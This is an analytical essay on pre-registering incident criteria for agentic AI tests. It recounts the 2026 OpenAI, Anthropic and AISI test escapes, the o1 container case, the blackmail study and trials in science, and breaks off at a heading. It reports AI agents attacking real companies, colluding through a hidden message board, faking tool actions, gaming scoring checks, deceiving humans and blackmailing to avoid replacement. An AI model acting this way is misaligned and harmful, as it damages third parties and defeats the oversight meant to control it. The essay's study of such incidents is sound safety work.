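# Deciding in advance what counts as a serious incident in AI agent testing

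## What agentic tests are and how their events get misjudged

An agentic test is an evaluation in which an AI model takes many actions with tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a network connection, to complete a task. AI companies (usually called labs), government institutes and specialist firms run these tests to find out what a model can do, most often before its release. Now and then an agent does something nobody planned for, such as reaching a computer outside the test or trying to deceive a stranger. Someone then has to decide whether the event is a warning about the model or a fault in the test. People mostly decide this when they already know what happened and who would be embarrassed by it. The alternative is to write incident criteria before the test. These are rules that sort possible events into classes and attach a response to each class.

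### A flag on another machine

The standard example of an agentic test is the capture-the-flag exercise, which AI testers borrowed from human hacking competitions. In the version that Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes, the model gets a fictional scenario and is told that a secret, called the flag, is on another machine on the network. It has to break in and retrieve the flag by whatever method it can find. The flag is usually a short string of text, so a program can score the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses these exercises extensively, and AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) listed automatic scoring among the format's advantages.

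A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The test environment consists of the computers, network and files that the agent gets, and it should have no connection to real systems. The harness is the software that runs the model as an agent, gives it tools and scores the result. Each run produces a transcript, which records the agent's actions and any reasoning it wrote out.

Test runs have become much longer. When OpenAI tested its o1-preview model in 2024, it allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. The safety-trained version of the model solved 26.7% of the high-school-level challenges and none of the college-level ones. Anthropic later counted about 10 to 34 hours of active work in each of the runs behind its 2026 incidents. Its first review covered 141,006 runs, which it searched using AI agents.

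Testers run many of these exercises with some safeguards off. Released models usually run behind classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests and actions. With the filters on, a model that could hack a server but gets blocked scores the same as one that could not hack it, so the tester can't tell which kind of model it has. OpenAI (2026) said it switched off its classifiers to estimate its models' maximal capabilities in the test that led to a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. AISI's requests in 2024 went beyond removing such filters and included "helpful-only" versions of models, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests. In the test that its *Incident Report* (2026) describes, AISI also gave the agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it.

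A test described as having "safeguards off" rarely has all of them off. Anthropic's models in the 2026 incidents still had their safety training, and only the filters and the usual monitoring were missing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that this was intentional. Without those safeguards, the test environment's boundaries have to provide protection that several layers share in ordinary use.

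### Why an odd event is hard to read

If an agent breaks into a server while helping someone with their taxes, something has gone wrong, but in a capture-the-flag exercise the same act is what it was told to do. The tester can therefore tell little from the act alone, and has to ask what the agent's instructions were, whether the environment worked, and whether the agent had reason to think everything it could reach was simulated.

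OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the 2024 safety report on that model, describes an event that is hard to judge. In one exercise, the model had to retrieve a piece of secret text, called a flag, from a container, a sealed-off software compartment that acts like a separate machine. A bug stopped the container from starting. When the model could not connect, it scanned the network and found a control interface for all the containers on the host, which a misconfiguration had left open. It briefly tried to repair the broken container. Then it started a new copy with a command that printed the flag into a log, and read the flag there.

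OpenAI called this behavior benign and within the range of normal troubleshooting. In the same sentence, it wrote that the example reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources, help achieve very different goals. Both descriptions fit the transcript. The first is more useful for judging whether the behavior caused harm, and the second for understanding what a model does when its task turns out to be impossible.

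The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 involved all of these difficulties. Claude, Anthropic's model, had instructions to capture a flag by breaking in. The prompt also described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Claude could therefore reach real companies' machines. Their realistic detail didn't show that they were real, because test builders add such detail on purpose.

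A broken test and a badly behaved model can occur together, so finding a fault in the test does not necessarily explain the whole incident. In a number of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope, but agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) allows for this by tracing each incident through a chain of causes, from design and training choices, to conditions in the environment (a vague task, a faulty tool), to the agent's own errors in understanding or deciding. Telling these causes apart takes activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools, much of which only the lab holds.

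### Four kinds of event

A *test artifact* is an event explained by how the test was built or worded, so it is weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. For example, if the target machine never starts, the agent might spend an hour scanning an empty test network for it.

A *safety-relevant incident* is an event in a test that caused or could have caused real harm, or that is evidence of dangerous conduct by the model. For example, if an agent writes in its reasoning that a server probably belongs to a real company and then tries a password on it anyway, that is a safety-relevant incident even if the password fails.

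A *serious incident* is a safety-relevant incident grave enough to require a fixed response, such as stopping the test, escalating it within the lab or reporting it outside. If the password works and the agent copies customer records, most people would want someone to be alerted.

A *near miss* is an event that only chance or a last safeguard kept from becoming a serious incident. In one example from AISI's test, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and invented identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Ezell and colleagues note that aviation and healthcare collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, because both reveal causes.

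Where these borders fall depends on the wording of the definitions. AISI treats its whole episode as a "serious incident", although the worst attempts failed and it found no resulting harm. That is sensible if attempts count, but if only results count, the refused code was a near miss. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions Ezell and colleagues adopt, uses results as the dividing line. It defines an "AI incident" as an event that leads to harm and an "AI hazard" as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. Neither term clearly covers an agent that attacks a simulated hospital while writing that it believes the hospital is real. Such an attack endangers nobody, but a tester would certainly want to know about it, so the definition of a safety-relevant incident above includes evidence of dangerous conduct.

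### Minimising and inflating

People misjudge these events in two opposite directions. One is to minimise them by dismissing a real warning as a configuration fault. This is easy to do in good faith, because there often is a configuration fault. Anthropic first judged the incidents it disclosed in July "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its makers and users intend). After a longer investigation, it called them serious and found "recklessness" in the models' conduct.

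People inflate an event when they present it as spontaneous even though testers built the scenario to produce it. The best-known case is blackmail. In 2025 Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it learned that it was going to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs the model threatened to expose the affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the scenario left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. A month later Fortune (2025) gave blackmail rates for models from several labs, ranging from 79% for DeepSeek-R1 to 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 96% rate comes from a scenario with only one real alternative to blackmail, so it doesn't show how often a model would attempt blackmail in other situations.

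Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, trace this error to research in the 1970s, when several teams believed they had taught apes to use sign language. That belief began to collapse when the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange with his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without noticing. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, see similar habits in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep bots out. Retellings tend to omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which the model could not do.

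Their chess example is more relevant to incident criteria. A study reported that models "hack" the game when facing a strong chess program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 did this, as it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted moves that were merely unexpected as hacks, and an unexpected move may just be a bad one, so nobody can tell from the count how much cheating went on.

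Contrived tests are still useful, and the post *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends them. A single contrived run can prove that a behavior is possible. A lab can also repeat the scenario on later models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, attempted no blackmail in any tested scenario, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The results become exaggerated when people repeat the percentage without describing the scenario. Summerfield and colleagues want better methods because they think the risk should be taken seriously.

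### Who has a motive for which error

Labs have a motive to minimise incidents because they sell the models, but they can also have reasons to exaggerate them. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that, after the disclosures of summer 2026, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful tools. There is better evidence of a motive in the case of the blackmail test. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". The results could still be accurate despite this motive.

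Campaigners push for both alarming and dismissive readings of test results. Summerfield and colleagues observe that most AI safety researchers act from genuine concern, which makes it easy to read too much into an alarming transcript, and that a small, close-knit group writes most of the scheming papers. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dismissed the blackmail study in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, saying that its creators had to rework the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result". A dated record of the prompt's drafts could confirm or refute a charge like that, but the final transcripts cannot.

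Outside evaluators can't see anything without the labs' cooperation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually open about the terms on which they examined the Hugging Face break-in. They took no payment, OpenAI could redact non-public information, and its feedback led to edits of emphasis and tone. An evaluator whose own test goes wrong has a different problem, because it has to divide the blame between the model and its own network. AISI, to its credit, wrote that its design choices had partly enabled the behavior.

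Journalists favor the more dramatic version of an incident. AISI asked readers to interpret its incident with "caution and nuance", but the headline above Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* said that agents had gone "rogue" again. Similarly, ZME Science wrote that o1 broke out of its virtual machine, whereas OpenAI reported that the model reached a control interface on that machine, inside infrastructure that stayed secure.

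Companies can benefit from comparing their incidents with a rival's. Anthropic's July post closes with a list of differences between its own incidents and those of OpenAI, which Fortune (2026) calls Anthropic's "bitter rival". Anthropic accurately noted that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown vulnerability to get out while Claude had used an open path, a contrast that was also convenient for Anthropic.

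A motive does not prove an error, and Anthropic published the correction to its own first reading. But an outsider who sees only a judgment made after the event has no good way to tell whether it is honest or just convenient.

### The proposal

Before the first run, the tester writes down which events will count as serious incidents, which will count as test artifacts, and what response each will trigger. The tester gives a dated copy to someone else so that later changes are visible. After the test, the tester uses those criteria to report what happened.

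In science, pre-registration means filing a dated plan before the data exist. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions alter measured safety, calls it the most important protection against after-the-fact rationalisation and finds it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". There are partial precedents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger, asks labs to state what evidence could have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. In 2024, AISI described its own "preregistration", in which staff approved the methods, the scoring and the expected form of the headline claims before starting work with the model.

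These precedents mostly concern the result that a test is meant to measure. A capture-the-flag harness checks whether the agent found the flag, but not whose machine it went through on the way. Incident criteria have to cover what the agent does on the way, which is harder to specify in advance. AISI said it had not anticipated behavior of the extent and severity seen in its own incident. Registration also doesn't remove a lab's motives, and a lab left to itself could register criteria so narrow that no event would ever meet them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends fixing harm categories and decision criteria beforehand because this "prevents post-hoc reframing", but it holds that no reform of method resolves a conflict of interest, so it also calls for independent evaluation.

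## How the test escapes of 2026 were judged

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had broken in while taking a hacking test. Anthropic then searched its old test records and found three break-ins by its own models, and on August 4 AISI disclosed another case. Each time, people had to decide how serious the agents' behavior was, and some later changed their minds.

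### Eight weeks at OpenAI

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must build a working attack on a particular software flaw. OpenAI released a technical report on August 26 that gives dates for what its staff noticed and, in most cases, what they did about it. For each date, one can ask what a written criterion would have required, but any answer relies on hindsight. It is easy to write a rule that would have caught a known event, and nobody knows how many false alarms the same rule would have raised.

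The first signal came in late May. Agents in training runs had been leaving notes for each other on an internal server that supplied their software packages. By May 26, some of them had used that server to reach the internet, which their environment was supposed to prevent. Around the same time, an internal team saw instances of disallowed internet access and an agent using the notes. OpenAI's chronology lists no decision in response.

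A rule requiring staff to escalate any internet access that the run's plan did not allow would have alerted someone senior in May. A careful tester could have written that rule beforehand, because the restriction already existed and nobody would have had to interpret the model's motives. But the rule would have had to cover training as well as tests, because OpenAI trained the model behind most of the July attack during the weeks when agents had both the notes and the unintended access.

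On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the test and found that agents were using the server to leave each other messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The report does not give their reasons, but the activity could have seemed innocent, since a hacking test is bound to produce scanning. For the same reason, a rule about hostile-looking activity would not have helped. A better rule would have covered contact between runs that were meant to be separate, or action against any machine except the assigned target. It would have required a pause on June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is again a judgment made in hindsight, and such a rule could have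 stopped a great deal of work, since OpenAI's later review found that agents probed out-of-bounds infrastructure more and more often over one of the training runs behind the model.

Late on July 4 the server failed under the agents' traffic. On July 5 responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it, and reported the flaw to the software's maker on July 6. The security work was quick, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered, even though the June 27 responders had identified the board eight days earlier. In hindsight, a criterion requiring only a written entry for each boundary violation could have helped without stopping anything, because the people handling the July 5 compromise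 could have read about the board.

Testing resumed on July 7, after a repair had closed the route that responders knew about, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. A restart rule written with hindsight would have required, as well as a repair, an explanation of what the agents had been trying to do and some evidence that they could not do it by another route.

Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's staff made no decision about this because they did not know it was happening. The company used monitors that read models' written reasoning on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is also made in hindsight,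 and even a perfect list of serious incidents would not have helped that week unless a person or an automated system had applied it to the runs.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 OpenAI traced another monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run, and this time it stopped the active runs. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

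Security monitoring raised alerts on June 27 and July 19, and both led to the same test. Staff let the run continue after the first alert and stopped it after the second. When the July alert arrived, nothing yet tied it to Hugging Face. Staff had been through a serious compromise two weeks before that alert, which may explain why they were less relaxed. Still, a written criterion is supposed to prevent that kind of inconsistency.

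OpenAI's descriptions of these signals also changed. Its July 21 announcement credits the company's security team with discovering the activity and leaves out the signals of May 26, June 27 and July 5. The technical report of August 26 includes all three. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI blog post from the same day, covers the May sightings and the July 5 response but leaves out the June 27 alert. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The blog post says "should have", which, unlike "could have", admits a mistake.

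The technical report offers a partial explanation for the misjudgments. Agents' behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety incident and security incident, so it can be unclear which specialist team should handle it. The July 5 response fits this explanation well, because the security team fixed a security problem and nobody asked what the agents were doing. OpenAI is now writing severity levels that define which behaviors staff must escalate, and it expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes.

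### What the outside investigators could see

Most of what outsiders know about what the agents did comes from Wijk and colleagues, who investigated jointly for METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. About 1,200 of them found the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

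Wijk and colleagues' account of the agents' reasoning makes it hard to blame the whole episode on a faulty test. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually stuck on those tasks. But the instructions told the agents to use only the intended flaw, and the researchers found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical and joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack began joined it.

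OpenAI set the period under examination, starting it on June 26, when a model gained administrator access to the package server, and ending it on July 13, when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. The transcripts support the end date. But the period leaves out the May sightings and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and almost everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or after. They had also agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, all about the models and the test. How well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI conducted its own investigation were out of scope. So although June 27 falls inside the period, the investigators did not assess the on-call staff's advice that day or the decision to resume testing. The public record of that advice and decision comes from OpenAI's own account. Outside advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike validated key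 findings in that account.

The investigation also had practical limits. The investigators spent six days on site over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had AI agents do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators report that their AI readers made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, and the AI reader's summary did not say explicitly that this was deceptive. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool actions that the agents had deliberately faked, although all the fakes that the investigators found were small and obvious.

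These limits cast little doubt on the broad numbers, which are based on the message board as well as the transcripts. The limits matter more for the detailed claims about what agents intended and how well they worked together.

### Anthropic's three verdicts

Anthropic started searching its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified three incidents by July 24. On July 30, Anthropic reported that agents had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The earliest of these runs took place in April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

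Nobody at Anthropic had classified these events at the time, because nobody had seen them. Anthropic said on August 31 that it monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The incidents involved three models, which reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The last column of the table comes from the longer assessment that Anthropic published on September 9, for which it re-ran the models from points in the original transcripts.

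| Model | What it did | Reaction to signs that the target was real | What the re-runs showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and never stopped for that reason | Attacked much less often after clues that it had no authorisation |
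| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems installed | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was simulated | Carried on at about the same rate when the evidence of reality was stronger, and gave up that route only when told outright |
| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped | Continued the attack in most re-runs |

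In July, Anthropic blamed the harness and operations more than the models' alignment, though it granted that there is no sharp line between the two. It gave four main reasons. The prompt wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and attacking was the assigned task. Anthropic also saw no model pursuing a goal of its own, and the newest of the three models stopped by itself once it realised where it was.

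The same post contained some of the evidence against this verdict. A false belief that everything is simulated cannot explain the four Opus 4.7 runs, because in all four the model came to see that the company was real. Anthropic answered that the model assumed the real company was part of the exercise. That is a mistake about permission, and it is more worrying because the model could have questioned the assumption and almost never did. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then tried to find money for a phone number, which it needed to get an email address and then an account on the package site. Anthropic remarked that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

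The August 31 post gave a second verdict, describing the incidents as a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. By September 9 Anthropic was calling the incidents serious and had withdrawn its July account of what the models believed. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so only about 1% of the time.

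Anthropic also went back to just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, edited the transcript to make the internet look more real, and re-ran the model from there. The share of re-runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the machine was a live host on the public internet stopped the model from publishing by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of cases. Weakening the model's belief that it was in a simulation mostly left its behavior unchanged, which suggests that the belief was not driving the behavior.

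Anthropic now thinks that the third and newest model may have stopped by luck, because it carried on in most of its re-runs. In July, Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better, because this model had stopped while the oldest had carried on. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and the older Opus 4.7 did so in 22%, so the model that looked worst in July no longer did in September. The exact rates should be read with caution, because an automated tool was actively trying to provoke bad behavior and the models correctly thought that the setting was fake.

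Anthropic had the incident transcripts in July. It explains the change by saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. One of its automated monitors has the same weakness. When shown the Mythos 5 transcript with the model's reasoning included, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The AI readers that Wijk and colleagues used had a similar tendency. A criterion that depends on what the agent believed is therefore risky to apply in the first days after an event, when the agent's own account is the easiest evidence to get.

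Part of the July verdict has not changed. Anthropic still believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented the incidents. It found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence, and it regards the behavior as a worse form of problems it had already described in earlier models.

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which it discovered in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. This brought the total to seven runs and four models. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially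 for eight weeks. It has promised access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information. This promised access is wider than the access OpenAI gave.

### AISI's faster call

AISI had the least trouble judging its case. On the morning of July 28, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within minutes, the team running the test began reading the agent's activity and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. It did not yet know whether the agent had thought the project was real. A week later it still could not say, but it called the event serious because the behavior was "possible, sustained, and new".

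The model was Mythos 5, which Anthropic was also writing about that week. In its July 30 post, Anthropic based its judgment largely on what the model believed, whereas AISI focused on what the model did. AISI's approach has held up better so far, although its case was also easier to judge. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so no barrier had been broken, and it stresses that no agent escaped from its test environment.

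AISI had run one exercise 122 times with seven models. It found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, spread across 10 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This should not be read as a stable rate. Most of the actions belonged to one agent's long campaign, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it left behind, so the runs were not independent.

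Despite the quick response, detection was slow. The activity had begun on July 25, and it was caught by a general security tool rather than anything built to watch the test. AISI had decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk for earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI also acknowledges in its technical report that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. Testers who write incident criteria in advance can make the same mistake if they don't revisit them as models become more capable.

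Other labs had test escapes too. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test.

### The argument over words

On July 21 OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". A spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2026) also called it unprecedented and said it marked "an important moment for AI safety". Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also called it "an unprecedented event" in a post quoted by ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defenses.

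"Unprecedented" is a fair description of the scale, since hundreds of agents attacking a company together without instructions seems to be new. It fits the individual acts less well. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had already broken into real systems in January, and on May 26 some of OpenAI's own agents had found exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to write to the platform. OpenAI considers the May activity unrelated to the July attack. "Unprecedented" also suggests that nobody could have foreseen the attack, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later admission about early signals.

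The suspicion that the disclosures were a publicity stunt is hard to believe in the Hugging Face case, because the victim had gone to law enforcement before OpenAI knew it was involved, and OpenAI later shut down the model responsible and paused training on others. A company can still describe a real accident in flattering words, and the phrase "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" in OpenAI's first announcement reads a little like a product description.

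OpenAI's August post calls the incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Its technical report from the same day sounds more reassuring. It describes "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which were impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents.

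In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public product's instructions and software, which gives the reassuring view some support. But at least one of the three ingredients is common, since agents at three organisations got stuck on their tasks in one summer. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of AISI's agents had a faulty prompt that made their task look impossible within the rules. Two of Anthropic's three July incidents began when a model could not reach its intended target.

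An article in The Next Web blames the evaluation supply chain rather than models escaping, because a single outside partner had built all four of the exercises that went wrong at Anthropic. This is half right for Anthropic's cases, where the internet connection was open by mistake. But the article also says "the model believed" the false claim about internet access, and Anthropic's September experiments give good reason to doubt that this belief explains what Mythos 5 did. The supply-chain explanation fits OpenAI's case poorly, because OpenAI ran that test itself and the agents broke out of an environment meant to be closed.

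Some headlines used the word "rogue". Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributes the idea to OpenAI, but the company's July 21 announcement does not contain the word, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of a "significant security incident". SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* applied the word to Anthropic's model. If "rogue" means that a model had aims of its own, the evidence is against it, because Anthropic and AISI both found agents trying to finish the task they had been given. OpenAI instead described its models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, which understates what happened because it suggests that they failed to notice the problem. Some agents on the board refused to take part because they judged the attack to be unethical, and OpenAI published excerpts from their reasoning. The models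 were therefore capable of noticing the problem, and most of them noticed it and went ahead.

The most colorful language describes the agents as a group. OpenAI wrote of an "ecosystem" and a "collective", and quoted agents that called themselves a "swarm". There is evidence of organisation. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that handed out hundreds of assignments, and others that gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the rest. But the group was also often inept. Agents blocked each other's work, ignored requests to pause, and spent days trying to fool a check on how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so fooling it could not have raised their scores. Wijk and colleagues warn that their AI readers may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Anthropic's experience with Mythos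 5 is also a reason not to adopt agents' descriptions of themselves, such as "swarm", too quickly.

The motive for the attack is disputed. OpenAI wrote in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, and in August it still named looking up solutions online as a main motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, since many of them already had the answer they were supposed to find. The difference hardly matters for a list of incident criteria, because the break-in was unauthorised either way, but it matters more to people trying to train the behavior away.

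OpenAI openly corrected other parts of its account. It first described the main model as "pre-release", then explained in an update dated July 28 that it was a research prototype never intended for the public. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are a failure of reporting only if they are made silently. Anthropic met that standard when it changed its July verdict in September, since the later post states what the earlier one claimed and why it was wrong. OpenAI met it less consistently. It dated its corrections about the models, but the public learned only after the break-in about the warnings its staff had seen in May and June.

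## What pre-registration has done for science

The labs judged their agents' behavior after seeing it. Scientists have the same problem with their own data, and many now address it by pre-registering their studies. Medical researchers began doing this on a large scale around 2000 and psychologists in the 2010s, so there is now some evidence about how well it works.

### How noise becomes a finding

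By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. If a heart drug does nothing and a researcher analyses the trial in one way, the risk of a false finding is 5%. But the researcher could also look at strokes instead of deaths, or only at men, or only at patients over 60. If they try k independent analyses, each has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing, so the chance of at least one false finding is $1 - 0.95^k$, which is 40% for k = 10 and 64% for k = 20. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, which makes the real figure lower, but it can still be far above the 5% that readers assume.

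A researcher can run into the same problem with a single analysis, as Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken explain in *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014). They imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do differently on a math test when the questions are about health care or the military. If the data show a difference only among men, the researcher tests the men and reasons that men are more ideological. If the difference had appeared among women, the researcher would have tested the women and reasoned that women are more sensitive to context. Either way, the researcher runs only one test and does nothing dishonest, but the 5% figure assumes that the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

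Gelman and Loken write a registered test as $T(y;\varphi)$, where y is the data and φ is the set of analysis choices, which the researcher fixes before seeing y. In the math example the choices depend on the data, so the test is $T(y;\varphi(y))$. Gelman and Loken call this a "garden of forking paths", because each choice looks like the only sensible one to the researcher making it.

The psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found a large, significant link between political extremism and seeing images as black or white rather than as shades of gray. Before publishing, they repeated the study with a large new sample and an analysis fixed in advance. If the first estimate had been right, the second study would have had a 99% chance of a significant result. It found no significant link (p = 0.59, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least as big as the one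 they saw 59% of the time).

Judgments about incidents can depend on the outcome in the same way. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the newest of its three models had stopped by itself. If the oldest model had stopped instead, Anthropic might have found a different reason for reassurance. Nobody can check, because Anthropic had not said beforehand what it would conclude from a model stopping.

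### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials had declared their main outcome in a public registry in advance, while none of the earlier ones had registered before publication.

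This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more directly involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin made some rival explanations look unlikely. For example, the later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones tested against a placebo. But they state that their design does not allow a causal conclusion. Disappointing results are also common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that the main outcome significantly favored the treatment in only 33 of 120 such trials.

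The most useful finding in Kaplan and Irvin's paper is that 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one. If their investigators had been free to choose a main outcome at the end, the success rate after 2000 could have looked much like the rate before. This shows how often investigators could have reported a benefit by switching outcomes, but not that earlier investigators did so. Seven of the 30 earlier papers named no main outcome, so they can't be checked for switching.

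### Registered reports and plain registration

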